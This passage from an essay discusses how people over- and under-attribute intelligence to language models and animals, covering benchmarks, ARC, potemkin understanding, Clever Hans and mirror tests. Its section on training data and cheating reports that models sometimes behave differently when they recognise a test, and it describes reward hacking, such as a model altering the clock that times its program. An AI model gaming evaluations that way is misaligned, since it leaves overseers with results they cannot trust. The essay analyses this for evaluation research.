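According to interpretationism, attributing a mind to an agent does not require the kind of fact about its mechanism that the observer has been looking for so far. Dennett held that an agent has beliefs and goals if the intentional stance reliably predicts a wide range of its behaviour, and that there is no further question of whether it really has them. On this view, someone who finds it reliably useful to describe a language model as wanting to finish a task and knowing how to do it is not wrong to ignore the model's origin.

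Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, applies a related view to language models. He argues that what intelligence "really is" matters less than whether people take a model to be intelligent. He compares this to a cooking competition, where the judges respond to the dishes and there is no independent standard of cooking to check them against. He accepts that a person's conversation comes from neurons firing and a language model's from statistical prediction. But nobody can manage a conversation by adjusting the other party's neurons or statistics, so in both cases people have to deal with what the other party says.

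Rapaport does not conclude that language models are intelligent, and he thinks people trust them too easily. He describes a user who talked to ELIZA while pretending to be Hamlet. Near the end, the program happened to repeat an earlier remark in a new context, which gave the user a new idea about the play. Rapaport comments that we learn more about the user from this than about ELIZA. The example also shows that a program can be taken for intelligent without being reliably predictable as intelligent. ELIZA impressed the user once, but anyone who expected a second insight would probably have been disappointed.

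An interpretationist can therefore still call an attribution faulty if it fails to predict what the agent does later. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a "knowing-doing gap" in language models, whose statements sometimes don't match what they do when they act as agents. Suppose a model explains clearly why one should back up files before deleting them, then deletes a user's files without a backup. An observer who described it as a careful administrator would have predicted the explanation but not the deletion. He can call his description wrong without knowing how the model works.

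In a study cited by Quattrociocchi and colleagues, Loru and colleagues (2025) asked people and language models to judge the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. Their final verdicts often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people often lowered their confidence or withheld a firm judgement, while the models tended to give confident verdicts. Describing the models as weighing evidence the way people do therefore fitted the easy cases but failed in the doubtful ones, where a user would most need to know how a model judges.

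People also say one thing and do another, and we still describe them as having beliefs. An interpretationist could try to defend any description of a machine in the same way, by adding that the machine was careless on that occasion or wanted something else. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that an observer who can freely adjust an agent's goals and failings can fit them to any behaviour. The interpretationist should therefore commit to a description before seeing the next result, and compare its predictions with those of a plainer one, such as that the model gives the most common answer in its training text. If the plainer description predicts the model's behaviour better, the interpretationist should give up the claim that the model is weighing evidence.

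## Exams written for people and given to machines

A scored exam still depends on a model of people, because its designer uses one to choose the questions and its readers use one to interpret the score. A marking key cannot be influenced by slang and typing mistakes, as Jones and Bergen's judges were. But if the model of people does not fit the candidate, accurate marking will not correct the mismatch.

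The Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense for machines, shows how the choice of questions can go wrong. In one item, a tree has crashed through a roof and the owner needs to have "it" repaired. The candidate must say whether "it" is the tree or the roof, and the answer changes if "repaired" becomes "removed". A person answers by thinking about damaged houses, and the designers expected that a machine would also need knowledge of the world. But according to Science News' *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests*, the wording contains statistical clues. A language model has read far more about repairing roofs than about repairing trees, so it could choose the roof without such knowledge.

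People also interpret scores differently depending on the machine. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, point out that when a program classifies X-rays well, nobody concludes that it understands vision. Its users only expect it to do well on similar X-rays. But when a language model passes a school exam, many people conclude that it understands the subject, as they would if a student had passed.

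### Construct validity

Psychologists call an ability such as intelligence a construct because they cannot observe it directly and must infer it from what people do. A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the general ability it is meant to measure. One way to check is to see whether its scores predict something else that depends on the same ability. For example, a university can compare students' entrance exam results with how well they later do in their courses.

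Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, warns that a test may be valid for one kind of candidate but not another. He imagines giving a dog an intelligence test that has been thoroughly validated on people. The dog would score zero, at least partly because it cannot read, although dogs clearly have some intelligence. So it makes little sense to call a test valid without saying for whom, and the test must be validated again for each new kind of candidate.

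Researchers compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, a post based on her 2025 lecture, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that most benchmarks lack construct validity because they predict real-world performance poorly. One reason she gives is that a language model can often piece together an answer from similar questions and answers in its training text, even if the exact question isn't there.

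Raven's progressive matrices, a test from 1938, show why a result may mean different things for a person and a program. Each puzzle is a grid of figures with one missing, and the candidate picks the figure that completes the pattern. The number of dots might increase by one along each row, while the shape around them changes from row to row. Psychologists have long used the puzzles to measure fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. They require no vocabulary or general knowledge, so a person who has not practised must work out the patterns on the spot. People who are good at this also tend to be good at other kinds of reasoning.

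Suppose a programmer studies the puzzles and finds that a dozen rules account for all of them. She writes a program that tries combinations of these rules until one fits the figures in the grid. The program could get full marks, but it could not continue the series A, C, E, because none of its rules is about letters. When she discovered the rules, the programmer did the reasoning that the test is meant to measure.

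A person could get the same score by learning the dozen rules from a coaching book, and it would be equally weak evidence of reasoning ability. For people and machines alike, the strength of the evidence depends on how the candidate got the score. A program that solved these puzzles would provide much better evidence if its makers had never seen puzzles of this kind and its training had included none.

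### Keystone questions

Mancoridis and colleagues explain why a short exam can work for people. Somebody could misunderstand a concept in countless ways, but people actually misunderstand it in only a few, and a good examiner picks questions that expose those few.

Take the concept of a haiku, which they define as a poem of three lines with 5, 7 and 5 syllables. Let X be all the text relevant to it, including possible definitions and poems. An interpretation is a function f that gives each item in X the value 1 if it counts as valid and 0 if it does not. One interpretation, f*, is correct. Let H be the set of interpretations that people might have, and M the set that language models might have. A keystone set S is a set of questions, with none to spare, such that

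for every f in H: if f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S, then f = f*

In other words, no person with a wrong interpretation answers all the questions correctly.

The table gives two mistakes a person might make and one a machine might make. The first mistake comes from Mancoridis and colleagues, and the other two are invented.

| Interpretation | Definition "5, 7 and 5 syllables" | 5-7-5 poem about frost | 5-8-5 poem about frost | 5-7-5 poem about tax |
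|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |
| Person who thinks the pattern is 5-8-5 | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| Person who thinks any three short lines will do | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Machine that knows the definition but judges poems by whether they are about nature | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |

If people make only these two mistakes, the definition is a keystone by itself, because anyone who gets it right also judges every poem correctly. The machine gets the definition right but misjudges two of the poems. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that were only facades.

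They show that keystone questions are a valid test for language models if M = H, which means that models can misunderstand a concept in exactly the ways people can. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, although their abstract says that exams for people are valid tests of models only if it holds. In the example, adding the 5-8-5 poem about frost to the exam would expose the machine, even though no person shares its misunderstanding. The exam needs only to satisfy

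for every f in M: if f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S, then f = f*

The questions therefore only need to rule out the wrong interpretations that the machine could adopt. It is hard to know which ones a new language model could adopt.

An exam that fails this condition can still be useful. Mancoridis and colleagues note that a model that scores 95% on a random sample of exam questions should score about 95% on another sample of the same kind. The score is unreliable only as a predictor of how the model will do at something else.

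### Correct definitions and incorrect examples

To test models for potemkin understanding, Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as keystones. They asked seven language models to define 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The researchers then tested whether the models could use the concepts they had correctly defined.

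| Task | Example | Failure rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying | Decide whether two words are a slant rhyme, or near rhyme | 0.55 | About 28% |
| Generating | Write an analogy about friendship that contains the word "gravity" | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing | Fill in the missing part of a haiku | 0.40 | 40% |

The rate for classifying is on a different scale. A model that guessed would be wrong half the time, so the researchers doubled the share of wrong answers so that guessing would score 1. A rate of 0.55 therefore means that the models were right about 72% of the time, which is much better than chance but much worse than you would expect from the definitions they gave.

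These figures also show how little an observer can learn about a model from a correct definition. The models defined 94.2% of the concepts correctly and produced valid examples for 60% of those, which is 57% of all the concepts. If they never produced a valid example of a concept they had defined wrongly, learning that a model had defined a concept correctly would raise the chance that it could produce a valid example only from 57% to 60%. If they sometimes did, the increase would be even smaller. An examiner would expect a much larger increase for a student.

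That expectation may be too generous to students, and the study did not measure how people would do on the same tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes they think no person who understood the concept would make, but they picked these examples to illustrate the point. Some tasks were hard enough that a student who could define the concept might well slip up. In game theory, for example, an outcome is Pareto optimal if nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. A model had to construct a game with nine outcomes, a specified number of them Pareto optimal, without using any number twice. Results also varied greatly between subjects. Gemini 2.0 failed to generate a valid example for any of the game theory concepts, while Claude 3.5 succeeded with every psychological bias it had defined correctly.

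Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a definition alone may not be a sufficient keystone, since a student who can recite the quadratic formula may not be able to apply it. They therefore simulated a stricter exam that also required several correct classifications, and found that passing it made models only modestly more likely to answer all ten further questions correctly. But that is a demanding standard, since a candidate who was right 90% of the time would get all ten right only about 35% of the time.

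It is also unclear whether the failures show wrong interpretations. GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, and then filled a gap in a poem with a word that did not rhyme. When the researchers asked whether the word rhymed, it correctly said no. A model with a fixed misunderstanding of rhyme would have defended its choice. GPT-4o seems instead to have had trouble applying a rule it could state and check.

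The researchers tested for this kind of inconsistency by asking models to produce examples and later judge them. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which work through intermediate steps before answering, scored 0.03 and 0.04. Despite its low score, DeepSeek-R1 failed 52% of the editing tasks in the main experiment, as many as any other model.

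The models in the main experiment date from 2024 and early 2025, and nobody seems to have published a replication with newer ones. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) reports a related weakness in models that knew the terms well and could tell when somebody used one in the wrong context, but failed to notice when a definition was incomplete and sometimes rejected correct definitions. A survey of the evidence by van Duijn and colleagues concludes that language models have a near-human command of linguistic form, while their understanding in use is "real but uneven". An exam that asks mainly for definitions would not reveal this unevenness.

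### The ARC puzzles

The AI researcher François Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, in 2019 to compare the fluid intelligence of people and machines. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The candidate has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right. In one puzzle, the rule is to cut out whatever is inside the largest rectangle.

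Chollet tried to base the puzzles only on knowledge that people are born with or acquire very early, such as simple notions of number and shape, and the idea that the world consists of objects. The exam's design therefore explicitly includes a model of people. The puzzles seemed to require flexible thinking because, as *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) points out, even recognising an object in a grid can require attention to context.

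For several years, programs did badly. The best entry in a 2024 competition solved about 54% of a hidden set of puzzles, short of the 85% required for the grand prize. Soon afterwards, an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solved 88% of another hidden set. People had averaged 64% on a somewhat easier public set.

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025), a study from Mitchell's research group, examined how such models arrive at their answers. The researchers used ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles that each focus on one idea, such as inside and outside. They gave 480 of these puzzles to three reasoning models and asked for both the finished grid and the rule behind it. They classified each rule as intended by the designers, unintended but consistent with the examples, or inconsistent with the examples,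 and compared the models' grids and rules with those people had produced in an earlier study.

| | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Wrong rule | Unclassifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

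The last four columns cover only puzzles with a correct grid. In Mitchell's summary, about 70% of the models' rules and 90% of people's were the intended ones. The figure for people leaves out rules that were missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those were unintended or wrong, people would do no better than the models. That is unlikely, but the omission makes the size of the gap uncertain.

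In one puzzle, the intended rule is to pick out the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule, which produced the right grid, was to take the second smallest of the values that occurred least often. It worked only because the researchers, like almost everyone who tests models on ARC, had given the models numbers in place of colours. A person looking at the coloured squares could not use this rule, because red is not smaller than green. In the terms of Mancoridis and colleagues, the rule belongs to M but not to H.

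People might use similar shortcuts if they saw numbers too, but nobody has tested this. Beger and colleagues reply that they are questioning the inference from a high score to humanlike abstraction, which the shortcuts undermine whether or not people would also use them. They don't regard unintended rules as mistakes, but such rules may fail in cases that look almost the same to a person. To find the lowest shape in a stack, Claude chose the colour that filled the smallest share of the area it spanned. This worked on every grid for that puzzle, but it would fail on a similar one whose lowest shape was more solid.

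The stated rules are also only indirect evidence of how the models solved the puzzles. They matched the grids that the models produced in 92% to 98% of cases, but a model could describe a different method from the one it used. When the researchers ran 48 of the puzzles three times, each model gave the same type of rule every time on only slightly more than half of them. It would therefore be too simple to say that a given model has or lacks the intended concept.

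### Tests of newer models

Beger and colleagues report that reasoning models now do better than people on the original ARC puzzles. AI companies routinely publish their latest models' scores on these puzzles and on harder versions. But a high score alone cannot show whether newer models use the intended rules more often, and Beger and colleagues did not classify the rules that later models used.

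They did run a small check on GPT-5.2, replacing the digits in the puzzles with symbols such as ? and &. This should make no difference to someone who has grasped the rule. GPT-5.2's average score fell from 79% to 65% on the original puzzles and from 23% to 15% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. So some of its success depended on the usual digits, perhaps because it had trained on similar puzzles, but it still solved most of the original puzzles without them.

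Asking for more answers is another way to find out whether a candidate has a general rule. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) created 1,600 new puzzles, each with three examples and ten grids to complete. The best of the eight language models they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, completed 63% of the grids. It got at least one grid right in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23%. If its successes had been spread at random, it would have completed all ten in about 1% of the puzzles, so it probably had a sound rule for some of them. For many others, one correct grid was poor evidence that it would complete the next. An examiner would normally expect a person who had worked out the rule to complete nearly all ten, though the study did not test people.

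Mondorf and colleagues also trained a very small network on these puzzles alone. With three examples of each puzzle, it completed 18% of the test grids. With 24, it completed 77%, more than any of the language models. The comparison is unfair to the language models, which saw only three examples and had no special training on the puzzles. Still, like the program for Raven's matrices, the network did well on puzzles meant to test general reasoning, though it could do nothing else.

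The language models may still have learned something general. Mondorf and colleagues examined Qwen3.5-27B's internal states and found that puzzles requiring the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, tended to produce similar states, even when the grids looked quite different. The states grouped more strongly by operation than by the designers' concepts, such as inside and outside. The model may therefore have abstractions that differ from those the exam was built around, although the researchers have not yet shown that it uses them to solve the puzzles.

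## When behaviour is selected because it looks intelligent

People often reward, train or choose an agent because it gives the answers an intelligent agent would give. They reward a right answer whatever produced it, so the agent may come to use any method that works, including one its trainers have never thought of. Without this selection, unintelligent agents would behave like intelligent ones only by accident, and observers would seldom overestimate their intelligence.

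### Clever Hans

In 1904 Wilhelm von Osten, a retired mathematics teacher in Berlin, was showing visitors a horse named Hans that seemed to do arithmetic. Hans answered questions by tapping a hoof, moving his head or walking over to things. Asked to add 2/5 and 1/2, he tapped 9 and then 10. *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911) reports that he also seemed to tell the time, name musical notes, and spell words using a numbered table of letters. Experienced teachers judged him to be at the level of a child of 13 or 14. Fraud seemed unlikely, because von Osten charged no admission and Hans answered some strangers even when von Osten was away.

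Hans's admirers used folk psychology to explain his failures too. When he got an easy question wrong, they called him stubborn. He tended to fail when the questioner did not know the answer, and they said he had noticed this and lost respect for the questioner. They therefore took the best evidence against his abilities as a further sign of intelligence.

In September 1904 a group of thirteen men, including a circus manager, a zoo director and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, investigated whether anyone was signalling to Hans on purpose. Different members watched von Osten's head, eyes and hands. They found no tricks and thought they could also rule out any familiar kind of unintentional signal. The group did not consider whether Hans could think, and it recommended further research, but many people believed it had declared that he could. Stumpf began a second investigation in October, and his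 colleague Oskar Pfungst ran the experiments.

Pfungst alternated between questions the questioner could answer and questions he could not. In one test, von Osten whispered a number in Hans's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could know their sum. Pfungst also fitted Hans with large blinders and had the questioner stand either in or out of view.

| Test | Correct with the questioner's help available | Correct without it |
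|---|---|---|
| Reading numerals, questioner knows or does not know the answer | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a written word, questioner knows or does not know the answer | 100% of 14 | 0% of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers, questioners know or do not know the sum | 94% of 31 | 10% of 31 |
| Wearing blinders, questioner in view or out of sight | 89% of 56 | 6% of 35 |

A horse that could read or add would have done equally well whether or not the questioner knew the answer. Hans could not have been just tired or upset by the blinders, because he answered well with them on as soon as he could see the questioner. In another 11 tests with the large blinders, Pfungst could not tell whether Hans had seen the questioner. This had been a bigger problem with an earlier, smaller pair, which left more than a third of 108 tests in doubt. Hans got 72% of those doubtful tests right, so anyone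 who assumed he had not seen the questioner in them would have concluded that he did not need to.

Pfungst found the signal by watching von Osten. After asking a question, von Osten leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. At the right number, von Osten's head jerked up slightly and Hans stopped. Other successful questioners, including Pfungst himself, made the same movements without knowing it. Once Pfungst could make them deliberately, he could get Hans to tap any number he chose. He told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent over until 20, and Hans tapped 20. Leaning further forward made Hans tap faster. Admirers had noticed that Hans tapped faster when the number was large, and thought this was because he knew he had a long way to go.

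Von Osten had spent four years teaching Hans with wooden pins, a counting frame and rewards of bread and carrots. The pins and words changed from lesson to lesson, but von Osten always straightened up when Hans reached the right number, and Hans earned a carrot by stopping then. Von Osten meant to reward counting, but he could see only that Hans had stopped tapping at the right number.

Pfungst concluded that Hans had an unusual ability to notice movements too small for most people to see, keep his attention on them, and connect them with a few movements of his own. This explained his performance without assuming he could do arithmetic. Pfungst did not conclude that animals cannot think, and he pointed out that the very dull lives of domestic horses might have held back their mental development.

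*Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) compares Hans to programs that learn to name the objects in pictures. Some of these programs are more accurate than people on ordinary pictures, but their accuracy collapses when someone alters the pictures too slightly for a person to notice. The programs rely mostly on superficial features such as texture. Nobody intended to teach them this, just as nobody intended to teach Hans to watch von Osten's head. Training rewarded correct names, and texture was often enough to find them.

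### Campbell's law and the rat-catching machine

Von Osten did not know what he was rewarding, but people can also prepare an agent for a test on purpose. The social scientist Donald Campbell argued that the more people rely on a measure to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, which is now known as Campbell's law. Stuart Armstrong, in *The flawed Turing test*, imagines a school inspector who hears pupils answer well on the French Revolution and prime numbers and play Mozart competently. The inspector then learns that the head teacher had predicted the questions and that the pupils had studied nothing else for three years. The pupils have real skills, but the inspector can no longer judge their general education from their performance.

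Armstrong applies the same reasoning to Turing's test. If a machine built to track rats across a city unexpectedly passed, he thinks that would be good evidence of intelligence, because nobody had designed it to converse. A pass by a machine built for the test would be weaker evidence, because its makers would have been trying to get it to pass by any means.

Observers start with a much lower prior that the rat-catcher is intelligent, since few people would expect intelligence from a pest-control system.

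| | Built to catch rats | Built to pass the test |
|---|---|---|
| Prior odds that it is intelligent | 1 to 99 | 1 to 9 |
| P(pass, if intelligent) | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| P(pass, if not intelligent) | 0.001 | 0.3 |
| Likelihood ratio | 500 | 3 |
| Probability that it is intelligent, after a pass | 83% | 25% |

A rat-catcher that passes is far more likely to be intelligent, because an unintelligent rat-catcher would hardly ever pass. This conclusion depends on knowing where the machine came from. If there is a 1% chance that somebody secretly installed a program built for the test in an unintelligent rat-catcher, its probability of passing rises from 0.1% to about 0.4%. The probability that a passing rat-catcher is intelligent then falls from 83% to about 56%.

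A commenter on Armstrong's post objects that nobody can teach to Turing's test, because it has no syllabus. The judge might ask whether a big toe is heavier than a jumbo jet, then whether a symphony is heavier than a sonnet, and then which of those questions is better for catching a computer. A program that relied on stored answers would need an answer for every pair of questions, so its table would soon be as unmanageable as Block's.

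This is a good objection to stored answers, but designers can also train a program on many conversations, including follow-up questions, and give it a character that excuses its mistakes. *Intelligence is not deception* (Pantsar, 2025) describes Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy and convinced 33% of its judges in 2014. Judges who thought they were talking to a boy writing in a foreign language were less likely to find an odd answer suspicious.

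Selection can mislead an observer even if nobody changes the agent at all. Suppose that a company has 20 versions of a program, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

An observer who hears only about the successful version will think that something with a 5% chance has happened. He needs to know how many versions the company tried.

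### A test inside a community

Pantsar proposes a test that gives designers less to optimise for. A system joins an online community, perhaps of mathematicians, whose members do not know that a machine has joined. It contributes as they do, for example by writing and discussing proofs, possibly for a couple of years. The organisers then find out whether the members recognised it as a machine. If it was the only newcomer, the organisers could instead ask members to rate the intelligence of various people in the community, and the system would pass if members rated it no lower than the others.

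Pantsar thinks the result would be most convincing if the developers had not built the system with the test in mind. The system would still need a human-looking name and perhaps an email address, but its work would have the same purpose as everyone else's. He also expects a community to have its own reasons to remove incompetent members.

How well this works depends on the community. Mathematicians check proofs, so a system that only imitated the style of mathematics would probably not last long among them. A similar imitator might last for years in a forum where people mostly exchange encouragement. Campbell's law also applies to Pantsar's test, because developers would start to aim at it if passing became important. Pantsar accepts that they could, but hopes that having to admit it when they published their results would discourage them. Even if developers did not aim at the test, a language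 model may have been trained on years of discussions in similar communities.

### Mimicry and gaming

Some birds act injured to draw predators away. Pantsar notes that researchers usually regard this as instinct. Natural selection has favoured the display because predators take the bird for an easy catch, although it can fly off. Two arguments about machine consciousness start from similar cases, in which an agent has certain features because of how observers respond to them.

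The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeremy Pober call the first of these the mimicry argument. It can be set out as follows:

1. People treat certain outward features, such as fluent talk about feelings, as signs of consciousness, because the two go together in human beings.
2. Some machines have these features because their designers made them resemble people.
3. This explains the features whether or not the machines are conscious.
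4. The features alone therefore do not justify the conclusion that the machines are conscious.

The argument does not show that the machines lack consciousness. It shows only that an observer needs other evidence.

The philosophers Jonathan Birch and Kristin Andrews describe a related gaming problem. Researchers look for signs of feeling in animals, such as whether a hermit crab will put up with stronger electric shocks to keep a better shell. A language model, unlike a crab, has trained on huge amounts of text in which people describe their feelings and discuss what counts as evidence of them. It can therefore produce the expected signs whether or not it feels anything, and a longer list of signs will not help if the training text covers those too.

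Much of this reasoning also applies to intelligence. People treat a fluent explanation as a sign of understanding because the two usually go together in people. But a model can be trained to produce such an explanation because people have written many like it, so the explanation alone is weak evidence of wider ability. Mancoridis and colleagues found that models could define concepts they could not reliably use, which is consistent with this.

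The third step is harder to carry over. Someone can consistently hold that a machine might imitate everything a conscious being does without being conscious. But if intelligence is the ability to reach varied goals in varied circumstances, a machine that imitated an intelligent person's successes in all those circumstances would be intelligent. An actor can copy a chess grandmaster's frown and confident manner without knowing the rules. But he would have to be able to play chess to keep producing moves as good as a grandmaster's in new positions with nobody to copy.

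The gaming problem is also less serious when the observer can check the result. If a model writes a program for a new task, the observer can run it. The training text may show what good programs look like, but it does not contain this program. A description of pain, by contrast, can match what people write about pain and still be false, and the observer has no independent way to find out.

Mimics sometimes have the quality they seem to be faking. In 1991 David Ritland and Lincoln Brower reported that birds found viceroy butterflies just as unpleasant as monarchs. Biologists had long believed that viceroys were tasty and were protected by their resemblance to the foul-tasting monarch. Children also learn a great deal by imitation, as Pantsar points out, and nobody doubts a girl's arithmetic because she began by copying her mother's sums. He distinguishes learning by imitation from designing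 something to impersonate.

That distinction is hard to apply to language models. A model trained to predict human text is trained to imitate it, whatever its developers intend. But the best way to predict the answer to a sum that nobody has written down may be to work it out. A commenter on Armstrong's post goes further and doubts that anything could perfectly fake human-level conversation without being intelligent. This may be true of perfect imitation, but real tests are short and imitations have flaws. The mimicry argument is therefore strongest for brief tests on familiar subjects and weakest for long, unfamiliar tasks whose results someone can check.

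### Training data and cheating

The simplest way for a language model to do well on a test without the intended ability is to have seen the questions in training. Mitchell says in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that this seems to happen rather often. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 30% of an exam and can answer half of the other questions. It will score 65%, but would score only 50% on an entirely new exam. This can happen by accident, because developers collect so much text that published exams easily end up in it. Armstrong recommends keeping tests secret for this reason, and Chollet held back 200 of his first 1,000 ARC puzzles.

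Developers also train language models on people's ratings of their answers. A rater who cannot check an answer can still judge how convincing it sounds, so the training may favour convincing answers over correct ones, just as von Osten's carrots favoured stopping at the right moment over counting. Language models can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently during it, which makes the result a poorer guide to their behaviour elsewhere.

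Checking results helps only if the check is sound. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In a June 2026 post, its estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating. METR did not regard the figures as robust.

When a model cheats on a task, neither success nor failure is obviously the right score. Suppose a model is asked to make a program run faster, but instead alters the clock that times it. Counting this as a success would credit the model with a skill it has not shown. Counting it as a failure could underestimate the model, because it might have been able to do the task honestly. Finding and altering the clock also takes some skill, though not the skill the task was meant to measure.

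### Morgan's canon

The psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed a general safeguard against over-attribution in 1894, ten years before the inquiry into Hans. According to Morgan's canon, nobody should explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one is enough.

Morgan's fox terrier, Tony, could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had seen him push his head between the railings in various places until he happened to lift the latch, and then take about three weeks to learn to do it smoothly. Getting out onto the road was his reward, and learning from that reward was enough to explain what he did. A visitor who hadn't seen this might have thought that Tony understood how the latch worked.

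Morgan argued that people inevitably interpret animals through their own minds, and that evolution gives them no reason to expect every species to share their faculties. He did not base the canon on a preference for simple explanations, because the simplest explanation of a clever action is often that the animal reasoned as a person would. He later added that an observer may explain an action by a higher faculty if there is independent evidence that the animal has it.

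It is not always clear which faculty is lower. People find long division harder than recognising a face, but engineers built machines that could divide long before they built any that could recognise faces. An observer who applies the human ranking to machines is again relying on a model of people.

Sober asks why an observer should prefer the lower explanation instead of suspending judgement. If both explain an action equally well, the action favours neither. Differences between species are a reason not to assume that an animal's mind is like ours, but not a reason to assume that it is unlike ours. For a close relative such as a chimpanzee, Sober's argument from common ancestry may even favour the higher explanation. Always choosing the lower explanation would also cause more under-attribution.

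The canon is easier to defend when there is evidence for the lower explanation. Morgan had such evidence about Tony because he had watched him learn. An observer also has some evidence if he knows that trainers rewarded an answer regardless of how the agent reached it, since this makes an agent without the ability more likely to give that answer. He has no such reason to doubt the ability of a wild crow that solves an unfamiliar puzzle on its first attempt.

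## Intelligence missed because it does not look human

People who credit an agent with abilities it lacks often find out when they rely on it and it fails. Under-attribution is harder to notice, because observers who have decided that an animal or a machine lacks an ability have little reason to keep testing for it. The mistake can last until somebody doubts the test. Morgan's canon doesn't help, since it guards only against over-attribution.

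### Gibbons and elephants

In one test of problem-solving, an experimenter lays several strings flat in front of an animal, which has to see which one leads to a banana and pull it. In Scientific American's *Different Minds*, the primatologist Frans de Waal recalls that gibbons did nothing in this test, and that researchers declared them less intelligent than other primates. But gibbons' hands are suited to hanging from branches and are bad at picking up thin objects from a flat surface. In 1967 Benjamin Beck raised the strings to about shoulder height, where the gibbons could grasp them, and they solved the problem.

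Beck's redesign is convincing because he made the strings easier to pull, but a gibbon still had to work out which one led to the food. The table uses invented numbers for an observer who starts by giving a 50% chance that a gibbon can work this out.

| How the experimenter presents the strings | P(success, if able) | P(success, if not able) | Probability of ability after a success | Probability of ability after a failure |
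|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat on the ground | 0.1 | 0.05 | 67% | 49% |
| Raised | 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% | 10% |
| Raised, with the experimenter pointing at the right one | 0.95 | 0.9 | 51% | 33% |

When the strings lie flat, failure is almost no evidence that a gibbon lacks the ability, because gibbons that have it nearly always fail too. Raising the strings makes both success and failure informative. If the experimenter also points, success is no longer evidence of the ability, because gibbons that lack it can succeed too. A good redesign therefore helps agents that have the ability much more than agents that lack it.

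The evidence about elephants is less clear. Two Asian elephants failed an earlier mirror test, in which the mirror was fairly small and out of reach of their trunks. *Self-recognition in an Asian elephant* (Plotnik, de Waal and Reiss, 2006) describes a second attempt. The researchers thought that an animal might need to explore a mirror physically before it could learn what it was seeing, so they built an elephant-proof mirror 244 centimetres square and put it where three adult females at the Bronx Zoo could touch it and try to look behind it.

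The elephants spent between 19% and 50% of their time close to the mirror when it was open, and at most 3.3% when it was covered. Two of them, Maxine and Patty, swung their trunks over the wall behind it, but did so much less by the fourth day. All three also did things in front of the mirror that they never did without it. Maxine put the tip of her trunk into her mouth there, as if to inspect the inside, and once pulled her ear slowly towards the glass.

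For the mark test, a keeper painted a white X on one side of each elephant's head and an invisible X on the other, in case the elephants could smell or feel the paint. The third elephant, Happy, visited the mirror twice, moved out of view and began touching the white mark. She then went back and touched it again in front of the mirror. She touched her head 14 times in all, 12 of them while she was at the mirror or within 90 seconds of leaving it. All 12 touches were on or near the white mark. If each touch had been equally likely to fall on either side, all 12 would fall on the white mark's side about once in 4,096 times. But an elephant that has started rubbing one spot will probably keep rubbing it, so the result is less striking than that figure suggests.

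Maxine and Patty touched neither mark, and Happy did not touch either one when the keepers marked her again on later days. Happy had passed on the first day, so a failure need not mean that an elephant lacks self-recognition. Plotnik and colleagues think it more likely that the elephants lost interest in the paint. They point out that fewer than half of chimpanzees pass in some studies. They also suggest that elephants, which throw dust and mud over themselves, may not care about a small spot.

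According to the Los Angeles Times' *But do they all think they’re fat?*, Gordon Gallup, who devised the mark test and took no part in this study, called the evidence "compelling". National Geographic's *Elephants recognise themselves in mirror* agreed but called for the test to be repeated with other elephants. Happy's success is good evidence that an elephant can recognise herself, but it does not show how common the ability is. It also does not show whether she passed because the mirror was larger, since Plotnik and colleagues did not give the same three elephants the mark test with a small one.

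National Geographic also offers reasons why other animals might fail. Gorillas may avoid looking at a face because they take it as a sign of aggression, and dogs depend more on smell than on sight. These explanations are plausible, as were some of the excuses that Hans's admirers made for him. An observer can always find a reason why an able animal might have failed. Such an explanation deserves much more weight if somebody removes the supposed obstacle and the animal then succeeds, as Beck's gibbons did.

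### Anthropodenial and anthropofabulation

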